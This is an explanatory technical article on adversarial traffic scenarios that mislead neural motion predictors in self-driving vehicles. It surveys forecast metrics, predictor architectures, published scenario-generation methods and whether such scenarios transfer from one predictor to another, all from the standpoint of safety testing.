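# Do adversarial traffic scenarios built against one motion predictor also defeat others?

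## Motion predictors and the scenarios that mislead them

Motion prediction, or trajectory prediction, uses the recent positions of nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians to forecast where they will be over the next few seconds. Self-driving vehicles depend on it because if they react only once another car is in their lane, it is often too late. The forecasting software is called a motion predictor, and today it is nearly always a neural network trained on recorded traffic.

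In the early 2020s, researchers began building adversarial scenarios, which are traffic scenes designed to make these networks fail. They take an ordinary recorded scene and change one road user's movement in small steps until the forecast is badly wrong. They usually do this against a single network, but the vehicle later tested with the scenario may well run a different one.

### From tracked positions to the brakes

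Perception software detects road users in the camera and laser data and tracks each one over time. This produces a history for each road user, which is a list of its recent positions, often with speed, heading and size. The survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025) places the predictor between this stage and the planner, the software that chooses the vehicle's own path.

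The predictor takes in the past motion of all nearby road users, usually along with a map of lanes and crossings. The lengths of the history and the forecast depend on the dataset. In *Wayformer*, Nayakanti, Al-Rfou and colleagues (2022) trained their model on Waymo recordings with one second of history and eight seconds of future, and on Argoverse with two seconds of history and three of future.

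The predictor outputs several possible paths because the same past motion can lead to different futures. If an oncoming car slows as it nears a junction, the predictor might put a weight of 0.7 on the car going straight on and 0.3 on it turning across the vehicle's path. The planner compares these paths with the one it intends to drive. The vehicle brakes if a path with enough weight crosses the intended one, and otherwise proceeds. The cycle repeats a fraction of a second later with one more observed position, so the predictor may correct a single bad forecast before it matters.

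Most benchmarks test only the middle of this chain. They supply clean histories and grade the forecast without a planner, which Wang and colleagues criticize.

### Scoring a forecast: ADE and FDE

The usual grades are distances. At each future step, measure how far the forecast position lies from the position that the road user really reached. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean of those distances over all steps, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step alone. With distances d1 to dT over T steps:

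ADE = (d1 + d2 + … + dT) / T, and FDE = dT

Suppose a car drives straight along its lane at ten metres per second, while the predictor forecasts a drift to the left. Positions come every half second, in metres along the lane and metres to the left:

| Step | True position | Forecast position | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 0) | (5, 0.3) | 0.3 |
| 2 | (10, 0) | (10, 0.9) | 0.9 |
| 3 | (15, 0) | (15, 1.8) | 1.8 |

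The ADE is (0.3 + 0.9 + 1.8) / 3 = 1.0 metre and the FDE is 1.8 metres.

When a predictor offers several paths, its error depends on which one is graded. Suppose it gave the drifting path a weight of 0.6 and a second, perfectly straight path a weight of 0.4. Its most likely path has an ADE of 1.0 metre, but its minADE, the error of whichever path came closest, is zero. Girgis, Golemo and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Variable Sequential Set Transformers For Joint Multi-Agent Motion Prediction*, report minADE over the five and the ten most likely paths, which is common practice. Thuremella, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Ensemble of Pre-Trained Models for Long-Tailed Trajectory Prediction*, object that minADE rewards evenly spread guesses, and that planners need one precise forecast to act on. The same adversarial scenario can count as a failure when the most likely path is graded and as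 a flawless forecast under minADE.

ADE and FDE measure the size of an error but not its direction. An error of a metre along the lane means the car arrives a little early or late, but a metre sideways may put it in another lane. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore also measure the average deviation to the left, right, front and rear. They treat an average deviation of more than 1.85 metres, half a lane's width in their data, as likely to have real consequences.

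### What the predictors read and how they combine it

A predictor's architecture is the set of inputs it takes and the operations that turn them into a forecast. Seven architectures recur in experiments on adversarial scenarios and in related comparisons.

The simplest is FQA, short for Fuzzy Query Attention, from Kamra, Trivedi and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-agent Trajectory Prediction with Fuzzy Query Attention*. It is a recurrent network, meaning that it goes through the history one step at a time and carries a running summary forward. It reads positions and nothing else. Its rule for the next step is almost school physics:

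next position = current position + last step's displacement + learned correction

The correction is the learned part of the forecast. It draws on the running summary, which can capture a driver's own speeding up or slowing down, and on a component that weighs how much each road user affects the others. When the correction is small, the forecast is nearly a straight line through the last two observed points.

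GRIP++ (Li, Ying and Chuah, 2019) uses no map and treats the scene as a graph, with a node for each road user and a link between any two that are close together. Because this fixed distance rule is crude, Li and colleagues add a second set of links whose strengths the network learns. The model first converts positions into velocities. It then alternates between layers that mix information between linked road users and layers that slide a small filter along the time axis (a convolution). A recurrent network then produces the future positions.

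*Trajectron++* (Salzmann, Ivanovic et al., 2020) also starts from a graph, but its links are one-way because a driver looks much farther ahead than a pedestrian does. A recurrent network summarises each road user's history, and a small convolutional network processes an image of the surrounding map. Unusually, the last stage forecasts acceleration and steering rate rather than positions, then runs these through a simple model of a wheeled vehicle, which rules out forecasts of a car sliding sideways. The output is a distribution over many possible futures.

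The family names are loose, then: all three of these models have recurrent parts, and FQA treats road users as a graph too.

The other four are transformers. Their basic operation is attention, in which each element of the input computes a weight for every other element and takes in more from those with large weights. No running summary has to pass through the history step by step. The four differ mainly in which elements they let attend to which:

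- AgentFormer, by Yuan, Weng and colleagues (2021) in the paper of that name, lines up every road user at every time step in one long sequence. One car's position two seconds ago can then bear directly on the forecast for another car. The map is optional.
- AutoBot, the model of Girgis and colleagues, alternates between attention along each road user's own history and attention across all road users at one moment. It adds features from a map image and produces all future steps in a single pass.
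- Wayformer reads the road user's history, its nearest neighbours, the road as line segments, and the state of the traffic lights. In its "early fusion" version all of these go into one shared attention network from the start.
- MTR, the Motion Transformer of Shi, Jiang and colleagues, in *Motion Transformer with Global Intention Localization and Local Movement Refinement*, reads position, size, heading, velocity and type of road user, together with the map. It keeps a list of "intention points", likely places for a path to end. As *LiMTR* (2024) describes the mechanism, each point gathers the relevant features of the scene by attention and yields one path with a probability.

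FQA, GRIP++ and Trajectron++ are older predictors, and AgentFormer, from 2021, is no longer recent either. It is harder to say whether AutoBot, Wayformer and MTR are outdated. MTR won Waymo's prediction challenge in 2022, according to *UniTraj* (2024), a framework that runs all three on common data. A later version, MTR v3, took first place in 2024, according to the reference list of *Mode-as-Sequence* (2026). In 2025, Thuremella and colleagues called all three predictors "previously state-of-the-art", but *Dynamic Intent Queries for Motion Transformer-based Trajectory Prediction* (2025) still ranked MTR among the top performers and built on it.

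Newer work mostly varies the transformer. *PanguMotion* (Ren, Li and Song, 2026) inserts blocks from a language model into a predictor, and *MoCAR* (2026) generates the forecast piece by piece, each based on the ones before, much as a language model generates text. By late 2026, MTR and Wayformer therefore serve more as reference points than as the state of the art, but they belong to the transformer family, which is still current.

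Driving software may still use predictor designs that are old in the research literature. When Zhang and colleagues tested Apollo 6.0, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, its predictor was a recurrent network that used two seconds of motion history.

### A car that sways inside its lane

Suppose a car is travelling in the lane to the right of a self-driving vehicle. The lane is 3.7 metres wide and the car 1.7, so a centred car has a metre of space on each side. Between its last two observed positions, half a second apart, the car drifts 20 centimetres to the left, too little for drivers in the next lane to notice. But if that drift continued in a straight line for another three seconds, or six more steps, the car would be 1.4 metres left of centre, with its left side 40 centimetres over the line. A predictor that relies heavily on the last two positions will therefore forecast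 a lane change, even though the driver actually steers back to the centre.

Learned predictors do more than extend straight lines, and some use maps, which may shift the forecast back towards the lane. But all seven models take recent positions as input, and the other driver controls those positions.

Zhang and colleagues produced such a case against GRIP++. A computer search moved the points of a neighbouring car's path by at most half a metre over three seconds, while keeping speed and acceleration within limits taken from recorded traffic. The forecast's average error to the left rose from 0.18 metres to 1.27 metres, and the forecast path crossed the self-driving vehicle's own. Under planning logic like that in Apollo's public code, the vehicle would then brake at 12 metres per second squared, which is greater than the acceleration due to gravity, risking a rear-end collision. The researchers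 also reproduced a fake lane change against Apollo 6.0 in a simulator, and the simulated vehicle braked.

This example was picked for display, so it gives little indication of how often such things would happen. It does show that staying below the paper's threshold of 1.85 metres does not guarantee safety, since 1.27 metres was enough here.

In another of their cases, the neighbouring car really was changing lanes, but its approach had been altered slightly so that the predictor kept forecasting it would go straight, and the warning came 2.5 seconds late. In a third, a car ahead varied its speed a little, and the predictor forecast braking that never happened.

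### Source models, target models and access

The source model, or surrogate, is the model someone tunes a scenario against. The target model is the one they then test the finished scenario on. In the fake lane change, GRIP++ was both, which makes it an own attack. If the same swaying car is tested on MTR, GRIP++ is the source, MTR is the target, and any harm to MTR's forecast is transfer.

The scenario designer's level of access to the model also matters. White-box access includes the model's internals, such as its gradients, which show how the error would change if a given position moved slightly. Black-box access means being able only to submit traffic and read the forecasts, or having no access at all. These labels describe access to a particular model, so the same scenario can involve both. For example, someone may tune it with full white-box access to an open-source predictor and then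 try it on a commercial one that they have never been able to query.

That last situation is an ordinary one for a safety assessor. A regulator may have a library of scenarios that academics tuned against GRIP++ or Trajectron++, because their code is public, and then receive a vehicle whose maker does not give access to its predictor. A developer can face the same situation if it tunes scenarios against its own predictor and replaces that predictor a year later.

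Even unaltered traffic recordings give some reason to doubt that scenarios that mislead one predictor also mislead others. Thuremella and colleagues listed the tenth of recorded examples with the largest errors for each of three models, AutoBot, Wayformer and MTR. Only 15 to 18 percent of each model's worst cases were on all three lists, and about a third were on that model's list alone. On MTR's worst tenth, MTR had a final error of 20.85 metres, compared with 13.91 for AutoBot and 13.77 for Wayformer, although MTR is by far the largest of the three.

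Part of that gap comes from selection, since cases chosen for MTR's poor predictions will tend to look better under any other predictor. But an adversarial scenario involves much stronger selection of the same kind, because someone has searched for the exact sway that most increases one model's error.

If a vehicle passes a library of scenarios built against another predictor, its own predictor may be robust to swaying cars, or the library may have targeted weaknesses that predictor doesn't share. A failure is easier to interpret, because the forecast did go wrong, but it doesn't show how much worse the forecast would have been in a scenario tuned on the vehicle's own predictor. Only experiments with both models can show whether, and how far, the result carries over from source to target.

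## How scenarios are tuned against a model

The source model of a scenario can be hard to identify because papers on scenario generation often use several networks, and a motion predictor can have any of three roles.

A motion predictor can be the model under attack, as GRIP++ was in the fake lane change. A predictor that has learned where cars tend to go can also supply realistic paths for simulated cars. DenseTNT, for example, which forecasts a path from a dense set of possible destinations, can supply these paths without anyone trying to mislead it. Researchers can also use a predictor's output to grade a scenario, for example by the probability the predictor assigns to the altered movement.

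A network is a source model only if the scenarios were tuned against it. A scenario library described as "built with DenseTNT" may have used DenseTNT only to drive the other cars, in which case testing its scenarios on MTR would not measure transfer from DenseTNT.

The roles can be hard to tell apart because one network can fill two of them. An attacker on a real road cannot know what the surrounding traffic will do over the next three seconds, so in one experiment Zhang and colleagues used GRIP++ both to forecast that traffic and as the model against which they tuned the attacking car's path. In *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*, Rempe, Philion and colleagues present STRIVE, a generator that uses one traffic model both to produce the motion and to grade its plausibility, while the software under attack is separate.

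Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, write the task in a form that fits most of these methods:

choose the change δ that maximises J(recorded scene, δ; tested model), provided that the recorded path + δ is valid

The tested model appears only in the objective, J. The recorded scene does not depend on the model, and the rule for what counts as valid usually doesn't either. What went into J therefore shows how closely a scenario is tied to one model.

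### Moving the recorded points

Zhang and colleagues shift the positions in one car's history and recompute whatever else the predictor derives from them, such as speed. In the simplest version they attack a single forecast. But the next forecast may correct a single bad one, so they also tune one path against K forecasts in a row. The search minimises

L = −[f(P1, F1) + f(P2, F2) + … + f(PK, FK)] / K

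Here Pk is the kth forecast, Fk is the car's true path over the same period, and f is a measure of error, which can be ADE, FDE or the average deviation towards one of the four sides. Because of the minus sign, L is smallest when the error is largest. ApolloScape, a set of urban recordings, has two positions per second. Each forecast uses a history of six positions, so an attack on six consecutive forecasts alters 6 + 6 − 1 = 11 positions.

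Zhang and colleagues limit the search in two ways, because otherwise it could put the car on the other side of the road. First, no point may move more than a metre. Second, the car's speed, its forward and sideways acceleration, and the rate at which each acceleration changes must all stay within three standard deviations of the dataset's average. That range would include nearly every recorded value if the values followed a bell curve. They also check three recorded points on either side of the altered stretch, so that the car does not jump where the altered and recorded paths meet.

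When a proposed change Δ to the history H breaks a limit, the method shrinks it:

θ = the largest number from 0 to 1 for which H + θΔ satisfies every limit

Suppose the search proposes moving three points by 0.2, 0.6 and 1.25 metres. The last shift exceeds the 1-metre limit, so θ, which scales all three shifts, can be at most 0.8. At that value the shifts become 0.16, 0.48 and 1 metre, so the one oversized shift also reduces the other two. If the car would still accelerate too hard, θ falls further.

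With white-box access, the search is projected gradient descent:

1. Start from random shifts.
2. Shrink them with θ until they are legal.
3. Add them to the history, run the predictor and compute L.
4. Work out from the gradient how L would respond to moving each point, and adjust the shifts to lower it.
5. Go back to step 2, for up to 100 rounds, and keep the best result.

The black-box version replaces the gradient with a particle swarm. Ten candidate changes move through the space of allowed shifts, each drawn towards the best point it has found and the best point any of them has found. This method needs only the model's forecasts, and on ApolloScape it degraded them about as much as the gradient version did.

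The source model affects this procedure only through its forecasts P. Replacing GRIP++ with MTR on the same dataset leaves the legal paths unchanged but changes which of them the search picks. The particle swarm depends on the source model just as much, because it optimises against the same forecasts, although it does not use the model's internals.

### Changing the controls

Which paths are legal depends heavily on the dataset. Under the three-standard-deviation rule, forward acceleration may reach 9.9 metres per second squared in ApolloScape and 2.6 in nuScenes, both urban datasets, but only 1.5 in NGSIM, which covers highway traffic. A hard-braking attack can therefore be legal in one experiment and illegal in another, even with the same car and predictor.

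Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022) object in *AdvDO* that such statistics are too coarse to keep a path realistic. They note that nuScenes contains accelerations above 20 metres per second squared, about twice what a top sports car can manage. This overstates the problem with Zhang and colleagues' rule, which uses the spread of the data rather than the maximum and gave a much lower limit for nuScenes. Only the limit for ApolloScape comes close to what a top sports car can manage.

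Their other complaint, that the rule limits the wrong quantities, is stronger. Sideways acceleration equals speed squared times curvature (one divided by the turning radius), so at one metre per second, the nuScenes limit of 0.94 metres per second squared permits a turn with a radius of about a metre, which no ordinary car can make. When Cao and colleagues reran the method, 9 to 14 percent of the paths in their main comparison broke a realistic limit on curvature.

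Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) got worse results with it on recordings from a driving simulator. The altered histories had average accelerations above 30 metres per second squared, roughly three times gravity. The researchers think the limits were wider because the recordings included some crashes.

AdvDO avoids the problem by searching over what a driver controls. A kinematic bicycle model, which treats a car as one front and one rear wheel, turns acceleration and curvature into a path, one time step Δt after another:

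new speed = speed + acceleration × Δt

new heading = heading + speed × curvature × Δt

new position = position + speed × Δt, in the direction of the heading

The search can no longer move one point by itself, because every change of control shifts all the later positions. For example, a car at 10 metres per second that steers with a curvature of 0.01 per metre (a circle of 100 metres' radius) for half a second turns by 0.05 radians, or about three degrees. If it then drives straight, it drifts 25 centimetres sideways in the next half second and keeps drifting until it steers back.

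First, though, AdvDO needs the controls behind the recorded path, and two positions a second are too few to estimate them well. It joins the recorded points with straight lines, fills in extra points, and then adjusts acceleration and curvature until a simulated car passes through the recorded points without exceeding a vehicle's physical limits. (The limits come from AdvSim, an earlier scenario generator.) Only then does it alter the controls, to minimise a loss with four terms:

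L = l_obj + α·l_col + β·l_bh + γ·l_dyn

- l_obj is the attack itself, the ADE of the forecast. It needs a minus sign if the search is to increase it. The paper's supplement prints it without one, but the description makes the intention clear.
- l_col discourages collisions. It averages 1 / (distance + 1) over the other road users, so it is largest when they are close.
- l_bh keeps the altered history near the original, with a tolerance of one metre.
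- l_dyn discourages unrealistic headings, speeds, accelerations and curvatures.

The weights α and β are 0.3 and 0.1. The controls have separate hard bounds. The search takes 30 gradient steps, with full access to the predictor and to every road user's past and future. To check realism, Cao and colleagues showed five licensed drivers 50 of the resulting paths, drawn on a map. On average, each driver judged that 2.2 of the paths broke traffic rules.

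Only one of the four terms, l_obj, involves the predictor. The better physics removes paths that no car could drive, but it does not make a scenario any less specific to its source model, because any of the removed paths might have misled every predictor or just one.

### When the recorded future is no longer the true one

All of these error measures compare the forecast with the recorded path the driver took after the original history. Once someone alters that history, the car may no longer be able to follow that path.

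Schumann and colleagues give the example of a car that turns left at a junction in the recording. An attacker alters the car's approach so that the predictor forecasts it will go straight on. Compared with the recording, this forecast is a large error. But if the altered approach leaves the car unable to make the turn, it will go straight on, as the predictor forecast.

As a rough example, suppose the car took the turn at 6 metres per second with a radius of 10 metres, which gives a sideways acceleration of 3.6 metres per second squared. Shifting its second-to-last observed point back by 75 centimetres and its last point forward by 75 stays within a one-metre bound. If the points are half a second apart, the apparent speed rises to 9 metres per second, and the same turn at that speed would require 8.1 metres per second squared, close to the limit of tyre grip. Limits on acceleration make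 such a sudden jump harder to produce, but a search for large errors would look for a gentler version.

The earlier methods partly address this objection. The check by Zhang and colleagues covers the first three recorded points after the altered stretch. AdvDO has two variants, one that fixes the car's state at the start of the history and one that fixes it at the end. In the second, the car finishes its altered history where the recorded future begins, at the recorded speed and heading, so it can still make the turn. Cao and colleagues introduced that variant as a stricter test, not to answer this objection, and it produced clearly smaller errors than the first. Some of the first variant's extra error may therefore be spurious, though the second variant's reduced freedom would also weaken an attack.

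Like AdvDO, Schumann and colleagues alter acceleration and curvature, but they do so for the whole path, past and future together. At each step, the search may change acceleration by up to 2 metres per second squared and curvature by up to 0.05 per metre. The resulting curvature may not exceed 0.2 per metre (a turning radius of 5 metres), and acceleration must stay within the range in the data.

To preserve the manoeuvre, they add a barrier to the loss:

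barrier = −ln(0.9 − d)

where d is the distance in metres from the recorded path. The figure of 0.9 is the space on either side of a 1.7-metre car in a 3.5-metre lane. AdvDO's l_bh has the same purpose but a very different shape. With x for the distance divided by the one-metre tolerance, it is x − sigmoid(x) + 0.5, where the sigmoid is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1.

| Distance from the original (metres) | AdvDO's l_bh, before weighting | Barrier of Schumann and colleagues |
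|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| 0.8 | 0.61 | 2.30 |
| 0.89 | 0.68 | 4.61 |
| 1.5 | 1.18 | not allowed |

AdvDO's term changes little at the one-metre mark, and after multiplication by 0.1 it is small next to a forecast error of several metres. The barrier rises without limit as the car nears 0.9 metres, and if a search step would cross that line, the method halves the step until it no longer does.

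Schumann and colleagues measure d in one of two ways for the past. The first compares each point with the recorded position at the same moment. The second compares each point with the recorded path as a whole, and adds the same-moment comparison only for the last observed point. For the future, they use only the distance to the path as a whole, so the car has to follow the recorded turn but may be early or late.

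Their ADE is still measured against the recorded future. If the altered car arrives two metres further along the turn, a forecast that correctly predicts this gets an error of two metres. Their method shows that the car can still perform the manoeuvre, which earlier methods mostly did not, but the measured error is not necessarily all the predictor's mistake.

Altering the car's future also makes a new objective possible, which the researchers call a false negative collision. One term of the loss steers the car's real future into the self-driving vehicle's path. Another keeps the forecast close to the one for the original traffic, so the vehicle gets no warning.

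As before, the gradient comes from one predictor, here Trajectron++, while the control limits and barriers would be the same for any other. Half of a false negative collision is independent of the predictor, however, because the cars are on a collision course whichever one is used. In these attacks the history changed by at most 5 to 7 centimetres on average. Many predictors would presumably give nearly their usual forecast for such a history, so this kind of scenario might transfer fairly easily, but Schumann and colleagues tried it only on Trajectron++.

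### Searching with yes-or-no answers

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DTP-Attack*, turn the problem around. The methods above limit the size of the change and look for the largest error. DTP-Attack sets the size of the error and looks for the smallest change that produces it:

minimise the distance between altered and original history, provided that the error exceeds a threshold

The only feedback the search gets from each trial is whether the prediction error passed a threshold. That threshold is an average deviation of 2 metres sideways for a fake change of direction, and 3 metres along the lane for fake braking or acceleration. For average displacement error (ADE), it is 7.5 metres in nuScenes and 3.5 metres in ApolloScape.

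The method tries random changes to the history until one works, however crude, then moves that one towards the original history until it only just works. It then alternates sideways and forward steps. A sideways step goes in a random direction at right angles to the line back to the original, which explores other changes without getting much further away. A forward step goes straight towards the original. If either step makes the attack fail, the method tries a smaller one. It stops when forward steps become negligible or after 1,000 rounds. In one run that Li and colleagues illustrate, the deviation from the original fell from 9.48 metres to 1.20 after 24 queries and to 0.29 after 2,007.

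The search applies no physical limits. Li and colleagues argue that rigid limits trap other methods in poor solutions, and that a path close enough to a real one will be drivable anyway. However, they count an attack as successful only if it also passes a check against a vehicle dynamics model. Success rates ranged from 41 to 81 percent, so staying close to a real path evidently does not guarantee a usable result. These figures do not separate undrivable paths from other failures, though.

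The term "black-box" needs qualifying here, because checking whether the average displacement error (ADE) passed 7.5 metres requires both the forecast coordinates and the actual future trajectory. Someone observing a finished vehicle can see only how it drives, which isn't enough to tell whether the ADE passed that threshold.

Judging from the algorithm, this search ties a scenario to its source model, if anything, more tightly than gradients do. It ends as close as possible to the boundary between success and failure for one predictor, so the scenario may fail against a slightly less sensitive model. Li and colleagues say that dropping physical constraints improves transferability across systems, but they ran a new search against each model, so their experiments show only that the procedure can be reused.

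### Generators that aim at the planner

Other researchers focus less on the forecast and more on finding traffic in which the vehicle collides or otherwise drives badly. If their scenario generators use a predictor, it supplies the other cars' motion.

In STRIVE, Rempe and colleagues target everything from prediction to control, which they call the planner, and treat it as a black box that takes in the traffic and returns the vehicle's path. Their traffic model is a variational autoencoder, a network that represents each road user's future as a short list of numbers, called the latent vector, and decodes all the vectors into paths. The decoder includes a bicycle model of vehicle motion, so even unlikely vectors yield physically possible driving.

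STRIVE keeps the recorded past fixed and searches over the latent vectors that encode the cars' future paths. At each step it decodes the paths and runs the real planner among cars that follow them. Because it cannot compute gradients through the planner, it adjusts an extra vector in the traffic model, which represents a stand-in for the planner, until the stand-in drives as the planner did. It then changes the other cars' vectors to make one of them hit the stand-in, while penalising movements that are improbable under the traffic model, far from the original scene, or likely to cause other crashes.

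STRIVE largely exempts the car closest to hitting the planner from the penalty on improbable movement. The training data contained no collisions, so scenarios in which every car had to behave normally would rarely include one. But the exemption also allows improbable driving. Cao and colleagues show a STRIVE scenario in which the attacking car drives on the wrong side of the road.

Some collisions are unavoidable, for instance when several cars box the vehicle in. STRIVE therefore runs a second search, which keeps the attackers' paths fixed and looks for a route the vehicle could have taken to escape. If it finds none, it discards the scenario. None of the attacks on forecasts includes an equivalent check.

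STRIVE tunes each scenario to a particular planner, using that planner's driving at every step of the search. It also uses a traffic model, but this does not make the scenario an attack on that model. A crash also does not show that the vehicle's predictor was at fault, since a planner can choose badly even with a perfect forecast. The predictor is still involved, because the altered future becomes its input history as the scene plays out.

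SAGE, the generator of Nie and colleagues, retrains its source of motion. For each scene, a pretrained motion model proposes a group of paths for an opposing car. SAGE sorts them into pairs of better and worse. Any path that respects the map beats any path that does not, and among those that do, a score for danger minus a penalty for unrealistic driving decides. Training then raises the probability of the better path in each pair relative to the worse one. Nie and colleagues train two versions in this way, one that favours danger and one that favours realism, and blend their weights:

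blended weights = (1 − λ) × realistic version + λ × dangerous version

Moving λ from 0 to 1 makes the driving steadily more aggressive without any new training.

According to Nie and colleagues, generators trained by reinforcement learning are tightly coupled to the driving agent they trained against, whereas methods that perturb or sample recorded traffic are typically "policy-agnostic" and so highly transferable. SAGE is policy-agnostic in that it can run against any vehicle, because it needs only the vehicle's path. But it computes its danger score from one specific vehicle's path, so a scenario made for that vehicle may not endanger another. At its most aggressive setting, SAGE caused a crash in 76 percent of scenes against a car that replayed its recorded path, and in 28 percent against a trained driving agent. These figures don't measure transfer, because a replayed car cannot brake,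 but they do show that the outcome depends heavily on how the car is controlled.

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) describes ADV-0, which makes the coupling deliberate. Here too a pretrained generator proposes several paths for the opposing car. ADV-0 estimates the driving agent's return for each, meaning its total reward for safety, progress and comfort, and picks among the candidates with probability

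P(candidate k) = exp(−Jk / τ) / sum of exp(−Jj / τ) over all candidates j

where Jk is the estimated return and τ controls how strongly the choice favours the worst case. With returns of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3 and τ at 0.1, the probabilities are about 70, 26 and 4 percent. Full simulation of every candidate would take too long, so the estimate comes from laying each path over routes that the agent recently drove. The estimates correlate with simulated returns at 0.77, which is good enough for ranking but ignores how the agent would react to this particular car.

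ADV-0 then retrains the generator on pairs of candidates, ranking them again as the agent improves. The scenarios therefore target one agent's weaknesses at a particular stage of its training. The study also reports that ADV-0's paths are less probable than the original generator's, and presents this as evidence of rare events. Low probability could equally mean that a movement is implausible, so the study's separate realism penalty, which stays comparable to that of other methods, is more useful.

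*Adv-BMT* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) builds each scenario backwards from a crash. It chooses a moment on the self-driving vehicle's recorded path and places a new car there, touching the vehicle, with a sampled heading and speed. A transformer trained to predict motion both forwards and backwards in time then works back in half-second steps to generate a path the car could have taken to the crash. At each step it selects one of 1,089 combinations of acceleration and turning rate, while the other road users keep to their recorded paths.

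Simple rules reject cars that hardly move or turn too sharply. The curvature limit is 0.8 per metre, equivalent to a turning radius of 1.25 metres. This is four times the curvature that Schumann and colleagues allow. In a comparison where the method had to redirect an existing car instead of adding one, the attacker also hit other traffic in 39 percent of scenarios, more often than STRIVE's attacker did.

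This search doesn't involve any predictor or planner under test. The scenario depends on the vehicle's recorded path and on the transformer that supplies the motion, so it has no source model in the way the fake lane change does. In the same comparison, Adv-BMT produced a collision in every scenario because it starts by placing one there. A vehicle that slows down half a second earlier than the recorded one did may not be at the collision point when the other car arrives.

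## How sensitivity and transfer are measured

Searches for attacks on forecasts usually try to increase average displacement error (ADE). ADE is less useful for judging the damage afterwards, because the effect of an error depends on where the self-driving vehicle is. A forecast that puts a car three metres too far left matters a great deal if the self-driving vehicle is in the left lane, but hardly at all if only a grass verge is there. Researchers therefore also count misses, measure errors by direction, and weight errors by their effect on the vehicle's plan. Transfer scores compare such errors across predictors, and the choice of formula can change the result by a factor of four.

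### Misses and off-road forecasts

The miss rate is the share of road users for whom none of the predictor's paths ends close enough to the true endpoint. Benchmarks define "close enough" differently, as Knoche, de Geus and Leibe (2026) explain in *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting*. Argoverse 2 uses a circle of radius 2 metres around the true endpoint. Waymo uses a rectangle aligned with the road user's heading, and its size depends on the road user's speed at the last observed step.

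Waymo's rule is awkward in an adversarial test because the attacker controls the observed steps. If the rectangle grows with speed, an attack that makes a car look faster also makes the test more lenient. Taking the speed from the unaltered recording avoids this.

The miss rate counts each prediction as either a hit or a miss, so it ignores some large changes in error and exaggerates some small ones. Under the Argoverse 2 rule, an endpoint error that grows from 1.9 to 2.1 metres adds a full miss, while one that grows from 2.5 to 9 metres adds nothing. The second case is common because many predictions miss before any attack. Cao and colleagues found that AgentFormer, even with a map, missed 28 percent of the time on unaltered nuScenes traffic.

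Another measure is the off-road rate, the share of forecasts that leave the drivable area of the map. It can be computed without the true future path, so it still works when an altered car can no longer follow its recorded path. But it cannot detect a falsely predicted lane change, because the next lane is drivable too.

Which predictor appears more sensitive can depend on the measure. Under the stronger variant of AdvDO, ADE rose more for AgentFormer with a map (1.56 metres) than for Trajectron++ with a map (1.32 metres). But Trajectron++ had larger increases than AgentFormer in FDE (4.46 metres against 1.94), miss rate (22 percentage points against 16) and off-road rate (8 points against 6). Presumably most of Trajectron++'s extra error came late in the forecast, which affects FDE more than ADE because ADE averages error over the whole forecast.

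### Sideways and lengthwise deviation

Zhang and colleagues measure how far a forecast strays to the left, right, front or rear with one formula:

D = [(p1 − s1)·r1 + (p2 − s2)·r2 + … + (pT − sT)·rT] / T

Here pk is the forecast position at step k, sk is the true position, and rk is a unit vector in the chosen direction. The dot product keeps only the part of the error in that direction. "Forwards" at each step is the direction from the true position to the next true position, so the four directions rotate as the road curves.

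The earlier forecast, which drifted 0.3, 0.9 and 1.8 metres to the left of a car driving straight, has a deviation of 1.0 metre to the left, −1.0 to the right, and zero to the front and rear. Because the measure has a sign, opposite errors cancel, so GRIP++ had an average sideways deviation of about one centimetre on unaltered ApolloScape traffic despite an ADE of 1.97 metres. A large average deviation to the left under attack is therefore almost entirely due to the attack.

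The half-lane threshold of 1.85 metres is a rather strict test for a forecast lane change, because it applies to the average deviation over the whole forecast. If a forecast drifts sideways at a steady rate over six steps, its average deviation is 58 percent of its final one, so an average of 1.85 metres puts the end of the path 3.2 metres to the side, well into the next lane. The car's centre already crosses the lane line at an average of about 1.1 metres, which may be why 1.27 metres was enough in the fake lane change.

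Half a lane's width has no particular meaning for errors along the lane. A car moving at 10 metres per second covers 1.85 metres in less than a fifth of a second. Zhang and colleagues report that 62 percent of their attacks passed the threshold, but this figure appears to pool all four directions. Lengthwise deviations were much larger on average than sideways ones (3.84 metres against 2.03), so the share of attacks that would put a forecast in the wrong lane may be considerably lower.

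### Errors weighted by the vehicle's plan

Knowing the direction of an error is still not enough to tell whether it matters to the vehicle. Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation*, weight each road user's error by how strongly the forecast affects the plan. They decided against running a planner on both the forecast and the true future and comparing the two plans, because the score would then depend on that planner and favour predictors whose output suits it.

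Instead they write down a cost for the vehicle's driving. It rises when the vehicle leaves the lane centre, points the wrong way, steers or accelerates hard, or comes close to other road users, now or at their forecast positions. They fit the weights of these terms to recorded human driving. The gradient of the cost with respect to a road user's forecast positions then shows how much the plan depends on that forecast. Its magnitude is the sensitivity, and the planning-informed (PI) error is

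PI error = average over road users of (weight based on sensitivity × ordinary error)

In one simulated scene, another road user approaches the vehicle head-on. Two forecasts have the same ADE (0.075) and FDE (0.15), but one veers into the vehicle's path and the other away from it. Their sensitivities are 0.90 and 0.21, and the true path's is 0.57. Each forecast's error is multiplied by one plus any amount by which its sensitivity exceeds the true path's, so the weight is 1.33 for the dangerous forecast and 1 for the harmless one. The weighted error is therefore only a third higher for the dangerous forecast, which could make the vehicle swerve. Ivanovic and Pavone give the difference as 25 percent, which is how much lower the harmless error is.

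Cao and colleagues computed planning-aware versions of all their measures. For AgentFormer with a map, the attack raised plain ADE by 85 percent and planning-aware ADE by 49 percent, which suggests that much of the extra error was in predictions that mattered less to the vehicle's planning. The absolute values are hard to compare with other work because, on clean traffic, planning-aware ADE is lower than plain ADE (1.38 metres against 1.83). The weights that Ivanovic and Pavone describe are never less than one, so they could not produce a lower value.

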